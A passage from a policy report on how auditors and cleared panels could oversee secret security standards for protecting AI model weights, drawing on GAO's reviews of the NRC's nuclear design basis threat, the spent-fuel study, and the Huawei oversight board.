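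On 16 November, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the GAO. The GAO had repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had approved, and Ueland's office disputed those findings (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he helped run, and said he had barely discussed his interest in the job with his boss (Heckman and Newhouse 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). By 1 December, a Senate committee had advanced his nomination, but Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping it out of a group vote on nominees (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

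If the Senate confirms Ueland this month, his term will run until late 2041, probably through many revisions of any lab standard. He may be a tough auditor. But if GAO declared an administration's secret standard adequate, people who doubted his independence could not check the evidence.

### Approval on paper

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Commission ordered quick security improvements at power plants, and its inspectors found that every plant had complied. In April 2003 it issued a tougher DBT. Operators had until late October 2004 to put new security plans into effect.

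Six weeks before that deadline, Jim Wells, a GAO director, testified to a House subcommittee chaired by Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican. Wells said in his testimony, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2004), that the Commission could not yet independently determine that each plant had taken reasonable steps to protect itself against the new DBT. The Commission was reviewing all the plans within six months, mostly on paper and without visiting the sites. GAO had read the draft plans for 12 of the 65 sites and found that operators had based them largely on a template. The plans often omitted where the guards would be stationed, how they would move to their defensive positions and how long that would take.

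Mock attacks would test the plans properly, but the Commission needed up to three years to conduct them at every site. It was also considering hiring the attackers from a company that supplied the guards at about half the sites.

That autumn, a spokesman could truthfully have announced that every plant had an approved plan, although most plants had not yet shown that their guards could stop the attack in the DBT. A regulator of AI labs could make a similar announcement after reading the labs' security documents. Wells told the public what evidence was missing without describing any plant's defences.

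### How the nuclear standard changed

Shays also asked GAO how the Commission had arrived at its new DBT. From November 2004 to January 2006, the auditors compared a description of the previous DBT, the draft that the Commission's staff sent out for comment in January 2003, the staff's final proposal that April, and the version the commissioners approved. They read the objections of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, alongside the commissioners' voting records, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision.

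The Commission's threat analysts started with intelligence reports. For each weapon or tactic, they considered which groups had used it, how often, in what sort of country and against what kind of target. They then collected comments from the industry while still revising the draft.

| Part of the DBT | Industry's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | GAO reported none | An increase, within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
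| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some sites had no room for barriers far enough away | Cut to the size the industry suggested | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some were too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Several removed | Two more removed |
| Help from an insider | The industry had found no cost-effective defence against a violent insider | Kept | Kept, but operators could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |
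| Weight carried by each attacker | GAO reported none | Based on the attackers' need for speed | Reduced |

The industry estimated that defending against one weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, and up to $2 million a year after that. It said another weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. The analysts kept one disputed weapon because terrorists around the world had used it extensively since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it.

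The commissioners' joint memorandum gave no reason for removing the two weapons. In the voting record, one commissioner described them as typical of an enemy of the United States, which plants are not required to defend against. Another accepted that the danger had grown, but wanted the staff to study whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle it.

### What GAO concluded

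GAO called the overall process "generally logical and well defined" and did not accuse the industry of dictating the DBT, but it found that the way the analysts gathered comments "created the appearance that changes were made based on what industry considered reasonable". Commission officials replied that further analysis of the intelligence had led to the changes, and that they had combined the two steps only to act quickly after the 2001 attacks.

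The caution was justified, because there was little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing that contradicted the Commission's reading of the threat. But GAO noted in its conclusions that the staff had adopted the industry's changes "even though the intelligence information had not changed". Analysts can honestly reach a different view after rereading the same reports, but the timing gives good reason for suspicion.

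The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, drew far harsher conclusions from the report. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* called the DBT "completely unrealistic" and said it reflected what the industry would pay for. Brian named the weapons she believed the commissioners had removed, and said that the Department of Energy made its sites prepare for three times as many attackers. GAO had published neither detail. Brian may have been right about the standard, but GAO's evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that concerns about cost and practicality had influenced a document that was supposed to describe the threat, and that the commissioners had not written down how much weight such concerns should carry.

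AI labs would raise similar objections. Defending against a bribed system administrator, for example, might require a lab to restrict its own researchers' access to model weights, which would slow their work. Officials could legitimately decide that the protection is not worth the slowdown. But they should then record bribery as a risk they have accepted, rather than leave it out of the threat description that an auditor would read.

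### What the auditors saw at mock attacks

GAO's auditors watched three force-on-force inspections at two sites, each with several mock-attack exercises. At one site, some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The laser equipment had problems, and some of the controllers who judged hits were plant volunteers with no security background.

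In two of the exercises, guards abandoned their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the DBT allowed, leaving a gap in the perimeter unguarded. A real attack could have involved more people. Defenders who know a secret standard can learn to pass the test in ways that would fail in a real attack. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by watching closely for the techniques in its standard and ignoring others.

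The inspectors stayed until the operator had installed more security equipment. Over the next six months the operator spent another $37 million on improvements, including raised guard posts and more cameras. GAO returned for a second inspection, in which the Commission concluded the site had defended itself adequately.

The auditors also noticed lapses in secrecy. On a safety walk before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see attackers taking up positions inside the protected area before the exercise began. GAO said only that the guards may have performed better as a result. A regulator relying on the official result would have had no reason to doubt it, so it helped to have an outside auditor present.

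By 30 March 2006 the Commission had tested 27 of the 65 sites against the new DBT, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006). Wells told Congress that it was too early to conclude that all the sites could defend themselves.

### How the Commission answered the recommendations

GAO recommended that an office separate from the threat analysts collect the industry's comments. It also recommended explicit, weighted criteria for deciding what a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against, and further work to make mock attacks more realistic. The Commission neither agreed nor disagreed, but argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement.

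GAO later marked all three recommendations as implemented. The analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before hearing from the industry, and another branch evaluates the industry's comments first. For the mock attacks, the Commission issued new instructions for controllers and endorsed computer simulation.

The case for closing the recommendation on criteria is weaker. In its note, GAO cites a March 2007 rule that added cyberattacks and waterborne bombs to the published DBT. The Commission also clarified that the "enemy of the United States" exemption was aimed at attacks typically only a foreign military could carry out. That narrows the exemption, but GAO mentions no weights or general test of what is reasonable in the note. Anyone who saw only the word "implemented" would probably assume the commissioners now had the criteria GAO had requested.

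### Two standards for the same material

The Department of Energy also has a secret DBT. GAO found in its 2006 report that the Commission's requirements for defending against sabotage that would release radiation were generally less rigorous than the department's. The department's DBT included several weapons that the Commission's left out, and adding them would have forced power plants to take substantial extra precautions.

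The following year GAO compared the two agencies' standards for weapons-grade nuclear material, which terrorists could use to build a bomb. The department oversees government sites that hold such material, while the Commission regulates private companies that process it, mainly under contract to the department. Before 2001 the agencies had tried to give the material comparable protection. By 2007 their standards differed, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), a short public letter that summarised a classified report.

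GAO gave several reasons. The department had relied on a 2003 government assessment of threats to nuclear weapons sites, which the Commission believed did not apply to commercial facilities. The Commission also limited its DBT to what it thought a private guard force could handle. The agencies had not fully shared classified information about how terrorists might misuse the material. Private sites also lacked the legal authority that government sites had to use heavier weapons and deadly force.

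GAO recommended a common DBT, and both agencies refused. NRC (2007), a letter signed by the agency's chairman, Dale Klein, argued that the sites hold material in different forms and quantities, which vary in how attractive they are to thieves. Klein said GAO had oversimplified these differences and given too much weight to the 2003 assessment, which was a Pentagon product and not the view of all the intelligence agencies. He also said the two agencies had kept each other informed about changes to their DBTs.

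Klein had a point about the material, since some forms are much easier to turn into a weapon than others. That would justify a difference based on the material, but the Commission had also based its limit on who employed the guards, even though a thief who wants uranium has no reason to bring a smaller team to a private site.

### Why comparison is a useful test

An auditor judging a secret standard directly would need to know how strong a real attack might be, which even the intelligence agencies may not know. Comparing two agencies' standards is easier. If one agency expects its sites to resist a certain weapon and another does not, the second agency should be able to explain why. The auditor can assess that explanation without determining how likely the attack is.

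The result is also easier to publish. GAO could tell the public that the nuclear standards differed and why, while withholding the contents of both. A bare statement that the Commission's DBT was adequate would have given attackers no more information, but readers would have had to take it on trust. Publishing the difference still carries some risk, because attackers learn which sites may be easier targets. GAO could reduce that risk by waiting a fixed time before publishing, so that the agency could close the gap but not delay the report indefinitely.

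Comparing two standards works best when different people wrote them using different evidence. GAO found that the two nuclear agencies had used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, so any agreement between them was weak evidence that the number was right. A difference between standards shows an overseer where to look, but it doesn't prove that the weaker one is inadequate, since the stronger one may be excessive.

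For AI labs, GAO could compare a secret standard with the strictest tier of the Pentagon's planned rules for AI contractors, or with the rules for national security systems. The labs would find Klein's objection harder to use than nuclear companies did, because copies of a model's weights are identical, while uranium comes in many forms. If the Pentagon keeps one copy on a heavily guarded network and the developer another on an ordinary commercial network, a thief needs only the less protected copy. An auditor could report that the standards for the two copies differ without describing either network.

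Agencies may still reject GAO's findings. In a 2008 review of research reactors, GAO urged the Commission to reassess the consequences of an attack using a wider range of expert opinion. The Commission disagreed with several parts of the report.

### Delay, requesters and power

GAO published its full account of the 2003 DBT three years after the Commission adopted it. By then the Department of Energy had replaced the version of its own DBT that GAO had used for comparison. A standard for AI labs might change several times in three years. Wells's interim testimony came after 17 months, which suggests that GAO can give useful warnings before it completes a full review.

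Secrecy causes further delay. GAO finished its classified comparison in February 2007, but the public letter did not appear until September. POGO's *GAO Report* blamed the delay on the two agencies, which it said took six months to agree on releasing four pages from a 40-page report. GAO said Shays asked for the public summary after receiving the classified report, and that its auditors worked on the summary from May. Congress could avoid much of the wait by ordering both the classified and public versions at the start.

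Shays requested all three reviews. As a Republican chairman, he pressed a regulator under a Republican president, and he continued as the senior minority member after his party lost the House. Oversight of a lab standard should not depend on having a member that persistent. A law could require GAO to review the standard every two years and compare it each time with at least one other standard.

GAO still tests restricted security programmes. Federal buildings have their own DBT, which the government does not release. In 27 tests in 2024, GAO investigators carried banned items, including batons and pepper spray, to the entrances of federal buildings. Contract guards missed the items in about half of the tests, and GAO published the result. The tests measured compliance, not the strength of the DBT.

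Like an inspector general, GAO can only recommend changes to a standard. Its recommendations carry weight mainly because committees can act on them.

### GAO on the five tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good at most agencies, weak for intelligence | GAO can demand a regulator's files, but it may not get the intelligence behind the standard and cannot freely enter private labs |
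| Independence | Strong in law, uncertain in late 2026 | The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, but Republican leaders skipped the bipartisan selection process |
| Competence | Strong on process, moderate on adequacy | Auditors can trace how a standard changed and compare it with others, but would need specialists to judge a lab's defences |
| Power | Weak | Agencies may reject its recommendations or carry them out only in part |
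| Informing the public | Strong but slow | GAO has publicly criticised secret standards in specific terms, sometimes years after agencies adopted them |

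## Do independent panels with clearances add anything?

A cleared panel is a group of outside experts whom a government allows to read secret material so they can judge it and report on it. The members are usually professors, engineers or retired officials who serve part-time. GAO's auditors could trace how the nuclear threat description changed, but they would have needed specialists to judge whether a particular attack would succeed. A panel can consist entirely of such specialists. It can also examine the government's own standard, unlike the private assessors that the proposed FRONTIER Act would license to check AI developers.

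### What makes a panel independent

Whoever appoints a panel can influence its conclusions just by choosing its members. A regulator could choose well-qualified people who already approve of its standard, and outsiders would see only their qualifications. The power to dismiss members matters just as much, because they may soften a report if they expect to lose their seats over it.

A panel also needs to choose its own questions. Suppose a regulator asks the panel whether AI labs can detect an intruder who uses a stolen password. The panel may truthfully answer that they can, even if the real weakness is that hundreds of employees can copy the model weights without anyone's permission.

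An agency has to check the panel's public report for secrets, and it can use the check to delay the report or weaken its wording. Congress could limit this by letting the agency identify specific secrets while leaving the panel to rewrite the sentences that contain them.

Panel members who disagree should be able to publish their dissent. If a panel must reach a consensus, its members may agree on wording vague enough for everyone to sign. A published vote of three to two shows readers that the question was close. A unanimous vote is also more convincing when members were free to dissent.

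### The study of spent nuclear fuel

In late 2003 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to arrange a classified study of how safely power plants store spent fuel, the used uranium rods that stay hot and radioactive for years. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the federal government on science, would conduct the study. Congress wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public.

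The Commission helped pay for the study, but the Academies chose the panel. They appointed 17 experts, two of whom resigned early in 2004, according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the public version of the report. The members included specialists in ballistics, heat transfer, structural engineering and terrorism, and one retired Commission official. Richard Meserve, who chaired the Commission until 2003, led the Academies' board on radioactive waste but took no part in its supervision of the study. He did comment on a draft, as one of 15 outside experts.

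The panel received secret information in closed sessions and heard from industry, independent analysts and the public in open ones, according to the National Academies' *Information-Gathering Sessions*. The open sessions affected the secret work. The National Research Council explains that some of the attacks the panel studied came from people who spoke at the open sessions, and others came from panel members or the Commission's own analyses.

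For each type of attack, the panel considered the most damaging version that was physically realistic, even if it would take unusual skill or luck. The Commission preferred "reference scenarios" based on past attacks or on its judgement of what terrorists might try. It argued that the panel's method would waste effort on unrealistic cases and mislead the public about the risk. A worst case is a poor guide to likelihood, but the Commission agreed with the panel's finding that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack on spent fuel, so its own choice of realistic scenarios also rested on judgement. A panel on AI labs would likewise have to choose between scenarios based on what foreign hackers have done so far and scenarios based on what the best of them could do.

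The main danger was fire. Plants keep newly used fuel in deep pools of water, and the fuel rods are clad in zirconium, a metal that can burn if it gets hot enough. If attackers drained a pool, a fire could spread from one bundle of rods to the next and release large amounts of radioactive material. The panel judged such an attack difficult but possible, according to the National Academies' *Summary for Congress*. It also found that operators could reduce the danger fairly simply by placing the hottest bundles among cooler ones and installing water sprays that would still work after the building was damaged.

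More reassuringly, the panel found that thieves would have great difficulty stealing enough fuel for a powerful dirty bomb, and that older fuel was safer from attack in dry casks, which are large sealed containers cooled by air. It said moving fuel to casks earlier might be prudent at some plants, depending on further analysis of each one.

The panel could say less about security itself. It reported that the Commission had not provided enough information to judge the improvements since 2001, and it recommended an assessment by an organisation independent of the Commission and the industry. The National Research Council said that some information, including details of the DBT, had been "difficult and in some cases impossible" to obtain. The members were cleared to receive the DBT, but their clearances did not oblige the Commission to share it. The panel also concluded that secrecy was slowing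 repairs, because plant operators and dry cask makers could not easily learn about weaknesses in their own equipment.

### Nine months to publish a summary

The panel delivered its secret report in July 2004, close to the deadline. Talks with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a public version began in August. In November the Academies asked the Commission to review a proposed text, according to the Commission's *NAS Document* (2004). The Commission considered the drafts it received "inappropriate for public release".

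The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then published its criticism of the panel's report three weeks before the public could read the report and check who was right. In a letter and report to Congress on 14 March 2005, the Commission summarised most of the findings, described some of the attack scenarios as unreasonable and said that several recommendations lacked a sound technical basis (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005). The director of the Academies' study called this "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

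Members of Congress had begun to press for publication. David Price, a North Carolina Democrat, wrote to the Commission in February, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in late March. Nils Diaz (2005), the Commission's chairman, told Price on 1 April that he regretted the delay and that the two staffs had reached an agreement on 30 March. The report appeared on 6 April. Markey called the Commission's objections unreasonable in a statement from his office, *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005), and promised an amendment to put the panel's recommendations into law.

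The public version contains every finding and recommendation in the secret one, some of them slightly reworded, but leaves out details that could help an attacker. In a second letter on 4 May, Diaz (2005) wrote that the public version held the "vast majority" of the information in the draft the Commission had reviewed. The Commission may have been right to remove the rest, but that hardly explains a delay longer than the study. Although the Commission was able to delay the report, it did not get the panel to drop a finding.

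The industry was unimpressed. The Los Angeles Times' *Threat Is Seen at Nuclear Reactors* (2005) quotes a spokesman for Exelon, the largest operator of nuclear plants, as saying he was "more worried about getting hit by a meteor". He pointed out that the pools were small targets with concrete walls five feet thick.

### What the Commission did with the advice

The Commission acted quickly on the simplest advice. It wrote to operators about protecting the pools in July 2004, the month it received the secret report. In February 2005 it issued detailed guidance, with further measures due by the end of August. It said it had taken many of its steps independently of the study, and in 2002 it had already ordered plants to prepare for a loss of cooling. The panel probably sped up work that had already begun.

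On the independent security assessment, the Commission told Congress that its inspector general, GAO and two standing advisory committees already served as reviewers. A second Academies panel, which Congress requested after the 2011 Fukushima accident, returned to this answer in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016). Commission staff told the panel that the advisory committee on reactors provided independent advice, but the panel noted that this committee does not review security. Staff also cited force-on-force exercises, which the panel considered valuable for testing guards but not a substitute for an outside assessment.

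The second panel found good progress on cooling the pools, and experiments by Sandia National Laboratories had confirmed that rearranging the fuel could help. But 12 years after the first report, the Commission had still not analysed the specific attacks described in its secret version. Remotely guided aircraft had since become common, and the panel noted that attackers might use them in those scenarios. It also found that staff could not adequately explain how they measured protection against insiders.

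The first panel's public list of recommendations made this follow-up possible, since anyone could compare what the Commission had promised with what the second panel found. But the second study came about only because of a nuclear accident. For an AI lab standard, Congress could schedule a follow-up in advance, perhaps two years after each report.

### The Huawei centre and its board

The British government took a different approach to Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment runs much of Britain's telephone network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined its products and source code for weaknesses. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

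In 2014 the government created an oversight board to judge the competence and independence of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). Its members came mostly from organisations with a stake in the result, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's British business, HCSEC, government departments, and the telephone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed.

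GCHQ also assessed the testers' technical skill, led the appointment of the centre's senior staff and, through the National Cyber Security Centre, decided which products the testers examined. A board with a majority of outside engineers would have been better able to notice a mistake by GCHQ.

The board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. Each year, auditors with security clearances examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, along with Huawei's cooperation. For 2020, they found that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late, a problem also seen in earlier years. They also found that a letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had lapsed on 20 December. The board concluded that neither problem had compromised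 the centre's independence that year.

The auditors did not assess the quality of the testing, the centre's physical and computer security, or whether the whole arrangement made sense. They could show that Huawei had not controlled the testers, but not that the testers would find a serious flaw. At an AI lab, an accounting firm could similarly confirm that a security team was free to report bad news without knowing whether the team was good at its job.

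### From reassurance to "limited assurance"

The board's reports were useful to the public because its overall judgement changed.

| Report | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | The board could give only limited assurance of this |
| 2019 | Still limited assurance, with no material progress on the faults reported in 2018 |
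| 2020 | No change in the level of assurance |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products, although it had fixed many specific faults |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) raised little concern. Its *2017 Annual Report*, published in 2018, was less favorable, and its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was more critical still. In the 2019 report, the board warned that future Huawei products would be difficult to manage safely until the company corrected how it wrote software, and said it had seen nothing yet to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to do so. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, approved the report.

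In both years the board also reported that the testing centre had done everything required of it. The board kept this judgement separate from its judgement of the equipment, which helped readers see that competent testers had followed the agreed procedure and that the equipment was still risky. A panel on AI labs could also grade compliance and adequacy separately.

The board published an unusual amount of detail, which it said it needed to justify the lower grade and to warn telephone companies that had no seat on the board. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, called the 2019 report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government up to then. The board also said the report had no confidential annex, so readers knew the board had not kept a harsher judgement for officials.

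In a statement from its chairman, Huawei (2019) said the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors, or secret means of access. But the report had said only that the defects were not believed to result from interference by the Chinese state. The testers had also struggled to prove that the source code they examined matched the software in British networks. Huawei demonstrated a match for eight products during 2020 and promised to do so for all network products sold in Britain from that December. An inspector at an AI lab would have a similar problem if the lab showed only its best-protected copy of the weights.

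### What followed the low grades

Despite two years of limited assurance, the British government decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of new mobile networks. In July it reversed the decision and told telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was a change in American export controls, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips and made its future products harder to assess. The board's next annual report, described in Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*, left the level of assurance unchanged.

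The reports had more effect on specific faults. In 2018 the board and the telephone companies told Huawei to stop relying on an old operating system that would soon lose its supplier's support. Huawei and its customers updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 percent during 2020. A further 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to deal with. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020.

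Parliament passed a telecoms security law in 2021, and the government used it the following year to legally require the removal of Huawei's 5G equipment. The board had provided evidence of poor engineering over several years, but ministers needed that law to force companies to follow the government's policy.

### Two American boards that lost their members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how much a cleared panel can make public. The president appoints its five members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the president's party. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the phone-records programme exposed by Snowden made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Three members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and two published dissents.

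Later that year the board reported on section 702, which lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Intelligence agencies declassified more than 100 facts about the programme at the board's request. Snowden's leaks had already exposed much of the subject, so officials had less to lose by explaining it. The board's requests were also specific, which made them harder to refuse than a general demand for openness.

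In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three to act. Two of them sued. In May a district judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling in July. The board's statute does not specify when a president may remove a member, so Walton had to infer protection from its purpose. Congress could make the protection explicit, but courts might not uphold it. The Supreme Court has narrowed such protections in recent years, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several agencies while their lawsuits continued, even though statutes explicitly protected them.

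The Cyber Safety Review Board was even easier to close. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major computer break-ins. Its members were senior officials and security experts from private companies, and they had no power to compel evidence. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

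Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key, and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board. A month after the report appeared, the company said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. It had begun a security programme before the report, but public criticism from a government board gave it a strong reason to do more.

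In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board was investigating a Chinese group's break-ins at American telephone companies and had not yet reported. Its members had no fixed terms or statutory protection that they could defend in court.

| Panel | Who chose the members | Who chose the questions | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel panel | The National Academies | Congress, though the panel added its own attack scenarios | Permitted, but the panel was unanimous |
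| Huawei board | The National Security Adviser chose the chair, who invited the others | The government set the scope, and its cyber agency chose the products | Consensus, with the final decision for GCHQ |
| Privacy board | The president, with Senate approval | Mostly the board | Published |
| Cyber board | Homeland Security | Mostly Homeland Security | None published |

The Academies' panel was the hardest for a president to remove, because its members held no government office. Neither the White House nor the Commission could dismiss them, though the Commission could delay their report and refuse them documents. But a private institution needs money and access, which an administration can withhold. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring each study by law and paying for several years in advance.

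### Who could serve on a panel for AI labs

Panel members would need to understand how a skilled attacker might steal model weights. They would also need clearances and could have no financial tie to a lab or professional tie to the regulator. Few people are likely to meet all these conditions. Most people who have defended a leading lab's systems did so as employees, and many of them own shares in the company. Most computer security experts with clearances got them through an agency or its contractors. Many university researchers have neither tie, but the clearance rules would exclude most of the foreign nationals among them.

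The nuclear and telecoms panels had the same trouble, though their subjects were less specialised. In early 2006 a newspaper reported that the Commission had refused secret information to another Academies panel, which was studying the transport of spent fuel. E. William Brach, a Commission official, replied that the panel had begun with safety and added security later. Only four of its 15 members had the right clearances, and he said those four got whatever they needed. The other 11 would have had to rely on their colleagues' account of the secret evidence.

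The Huawei centre had about 40 posts to fill, and it rejected many applicants in 2018 because they were unlikely to get a clearance. One recruit failed the vetting after starting work and had to leave. Vetting typically took six months, and during the pandemic one employee waited more than a year. A panel that started recruiting when Congress ordered a review could easily wait half a year for its members to get access.

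An AI panel could avoid some of this by dividing the expertise among its members. It might need only two or three people who have worked inside a leading lab, provided they have left and sold their shares. Others could come from fields where more people already have clearances, such as staff vetting, computer hardware security and simulated attacks on government networks. National laboratories employ many such people, though a laboratory that works for the regulator would have a conflict of interest. The government could also clear a pool of candidates in advance and let an outside institution select each panel from it.

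Disclosure and recusal can deal with smaller conflicts of interest. The Cyber Safety Review Board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because the companies compete. Recusal is harder when a panel judges a standard for the whole industry, since every lab has an interest in the outcome.

### Credibility without power

A panel that can only advise may do harm by making a weak standard look respectable. The regulator can cite the panel's distinguished members while ignoring their recommendations. In its letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the spent fuel study reinforced the validity of the commission's own work, even as it rejected several of the study's recommendations. Huawei used a damning report in much the same way. People who read only the replies might have thought both panels had approved.

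Defenders of panels answer that publishing a grade gives a panel power. Companies, journalists and members of Congress can understand a fall from "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance" without reading the technical evidence, and officials then have to explain it. The Huawei case partly supports this. The low grade embarrassed the company, and Huawei repaired many specific faults under the board's scrutiny, but the grade did not improve its general engineering or decide government policy. Grades also need fixed meanings, because a panel that can choose new words each year can avoid admitting that its opinion has changed.

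Congress could attach consequences to the grade. If a panel gave an AI lab standard only limited assurance, the law might require the regulator to revise the standard within 180 days or explain publicly why it would not. The panel would still have no authority over the labs, but the regulator could no longer ignore the panel's grade without attracting attention.

### Panels on the five tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
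|---|---|---|
| Access | Moderate | Clearances let members read secrets, but a regulator may still withhold key documents |
| Independence | From weak to strong | An outside institution can protect its members, while a president or department can empty a government board |
| Competence | Potentially the strongest | A panel can recruit specialists for a particular question, if enough of them have clearances and no conflicts |
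| Power | Weak | Panels advise, and other people decide whether to act |
| Informing the public | Strong when the panel controls its text | Grades and dissents can reveal bad news, though a security review may delay them |

The spent fuel study suggests two further rules for a panel on AI labs. The Commission gave the spent fuel panel additional information about the DBT seven months after that panel had finished its secret report, so members of an AI panel should have a legal right to the full standard and the threat assessments behind it from their first day. The agency's security review should also have a deadline of perhaps 60 days, after which the panel could publish everything except the specific passages still in dispute and state how many it had left out.

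## How much can be published without helping an attacker?

After a panel or an auditor has judged a secret standard, somebody must still decide how much of the standard and the verdict to publish. Some parts of a standard would help a thief much more than others.

### From the safest facts to the riskiest

| Information | What the public learns | What an attacker learns | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
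| That the standard exists, and under which law | That there is something to ask about | Almost nothing | At once |
| Whom it covers | Which labs must protect their models | Which labs need not | At once |
| Who checks it | Whom to hold responsible | Which office to spy on | At once |
| How often officials revise it | Whether it keeps up with attackers | Perhaps that someone noticed a break-in | On fixed dates |
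| Counts of tests and failures | Whether labs comply | Roughly how often a test attack succeeds | Yearly, as totals |
| Time to repair | Whether failures lead to repairs | How long a known flaw may stay open | Yearly, after the repairs |
| General threat categories | Whether the standard omits a type of attack | The same | At once |
| Exact attacker assumptions | How demanding the standard is | How strong an attack would exceed it | Seldom while labs rely on them |
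| Named weaknesses | How serious a failure was | Where to strike | After repair |

The first three items carry little risk. Foreign intelligence services can already identify the leading AI labs from the news. A list of covered labs does reveal which ones the standard leaves out, but thieves can probe those labs themselves, while legislators and customers may have no other way to notice the gap. Revision dates are also safe to publish if the regulator fixes them in advance, because thieves then can't infer from the timing of a revision whether anyone has detected them.

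Whether to publish the list of threat categories is a harder decision. If a public list omits bribed employees, attackers learn that labs may be unprepared for bribery, but critics learn it too and can press the regulator to fill the gap. If the list were secret, critics would not learn of the omission, though a foreign intelligence service might still discover it through spying.

Publishing exact attacker assumptions is much riskier, although an overseer can discuss them without publishing the details, as GAO did when it criticised the nuclear standard in 2006. Combining harmless facts can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a regulator might announce that one lab failed a test, that the failure involved staff access and that repairs took eight months. Anyone who remembers which lab reorganised its staff access that year could probably identify the lab that failed.

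### A public rule with secret numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the threat categories but withholds the exact assumptions. Its public rule, 10 CFR 73.1, outlines the design basis threat. The current text, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes some features of a physical attack in detail. The attackers may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. An employee may help them passively, by giving them information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the violence.

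The rule is far less informative about computers. The whole entry reads "A cyber attack", which could mean an attack by an amateur or by a foreign intelligence service. That may be tolerable at a nuclear plant, where guards and barriers provide much of the protection. But an AI lab's most valuable property is a computer file, so a rule drafted in the same way would leave the public knowing almost nothing. A useful public rule for labs would have to distinguish attackers by their skill, money and inside help.

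The Commission keeps the numbers and specific weapons in restricted "adversary characteristics documents". It said in *Design Basis Threat* (NRC, 2007), the notice that accompanied the revised rule, that it could change these documents without changing the rule, as long as the changes stayed within the rule's wording. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The Commission replied that the documents were only guidance, that the public rule contained every binding requirement, and that people could comment without seeing anything secret. It had received 919 comments, some of which argued for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 2001.

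Those commenters could say what number they wanted, but could not find out how far the Commission's number fell short of it. The claim that the documents are merely guidance is also hard to reconcile with how plants use them. The rule requires defence against "suitable weapons", and an operator has to know which weapons those are before it can build a wall to stop them.

Two practices described in the same notice would be worth copying. The Commission had shown drafts of the secret documents to the industry's trade association and to New Jersey and Illinois, which had obtained clearance and established a need to know. A state with AI labs could likewise read a lab standard on its residents' behalf. The Commission also agreed to write an evaluation whenever a new threat led it to change the secret documents. A regulator of AI labs could publish a dated notice of each evaluation, much like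 Rudesill's "bell ringer".

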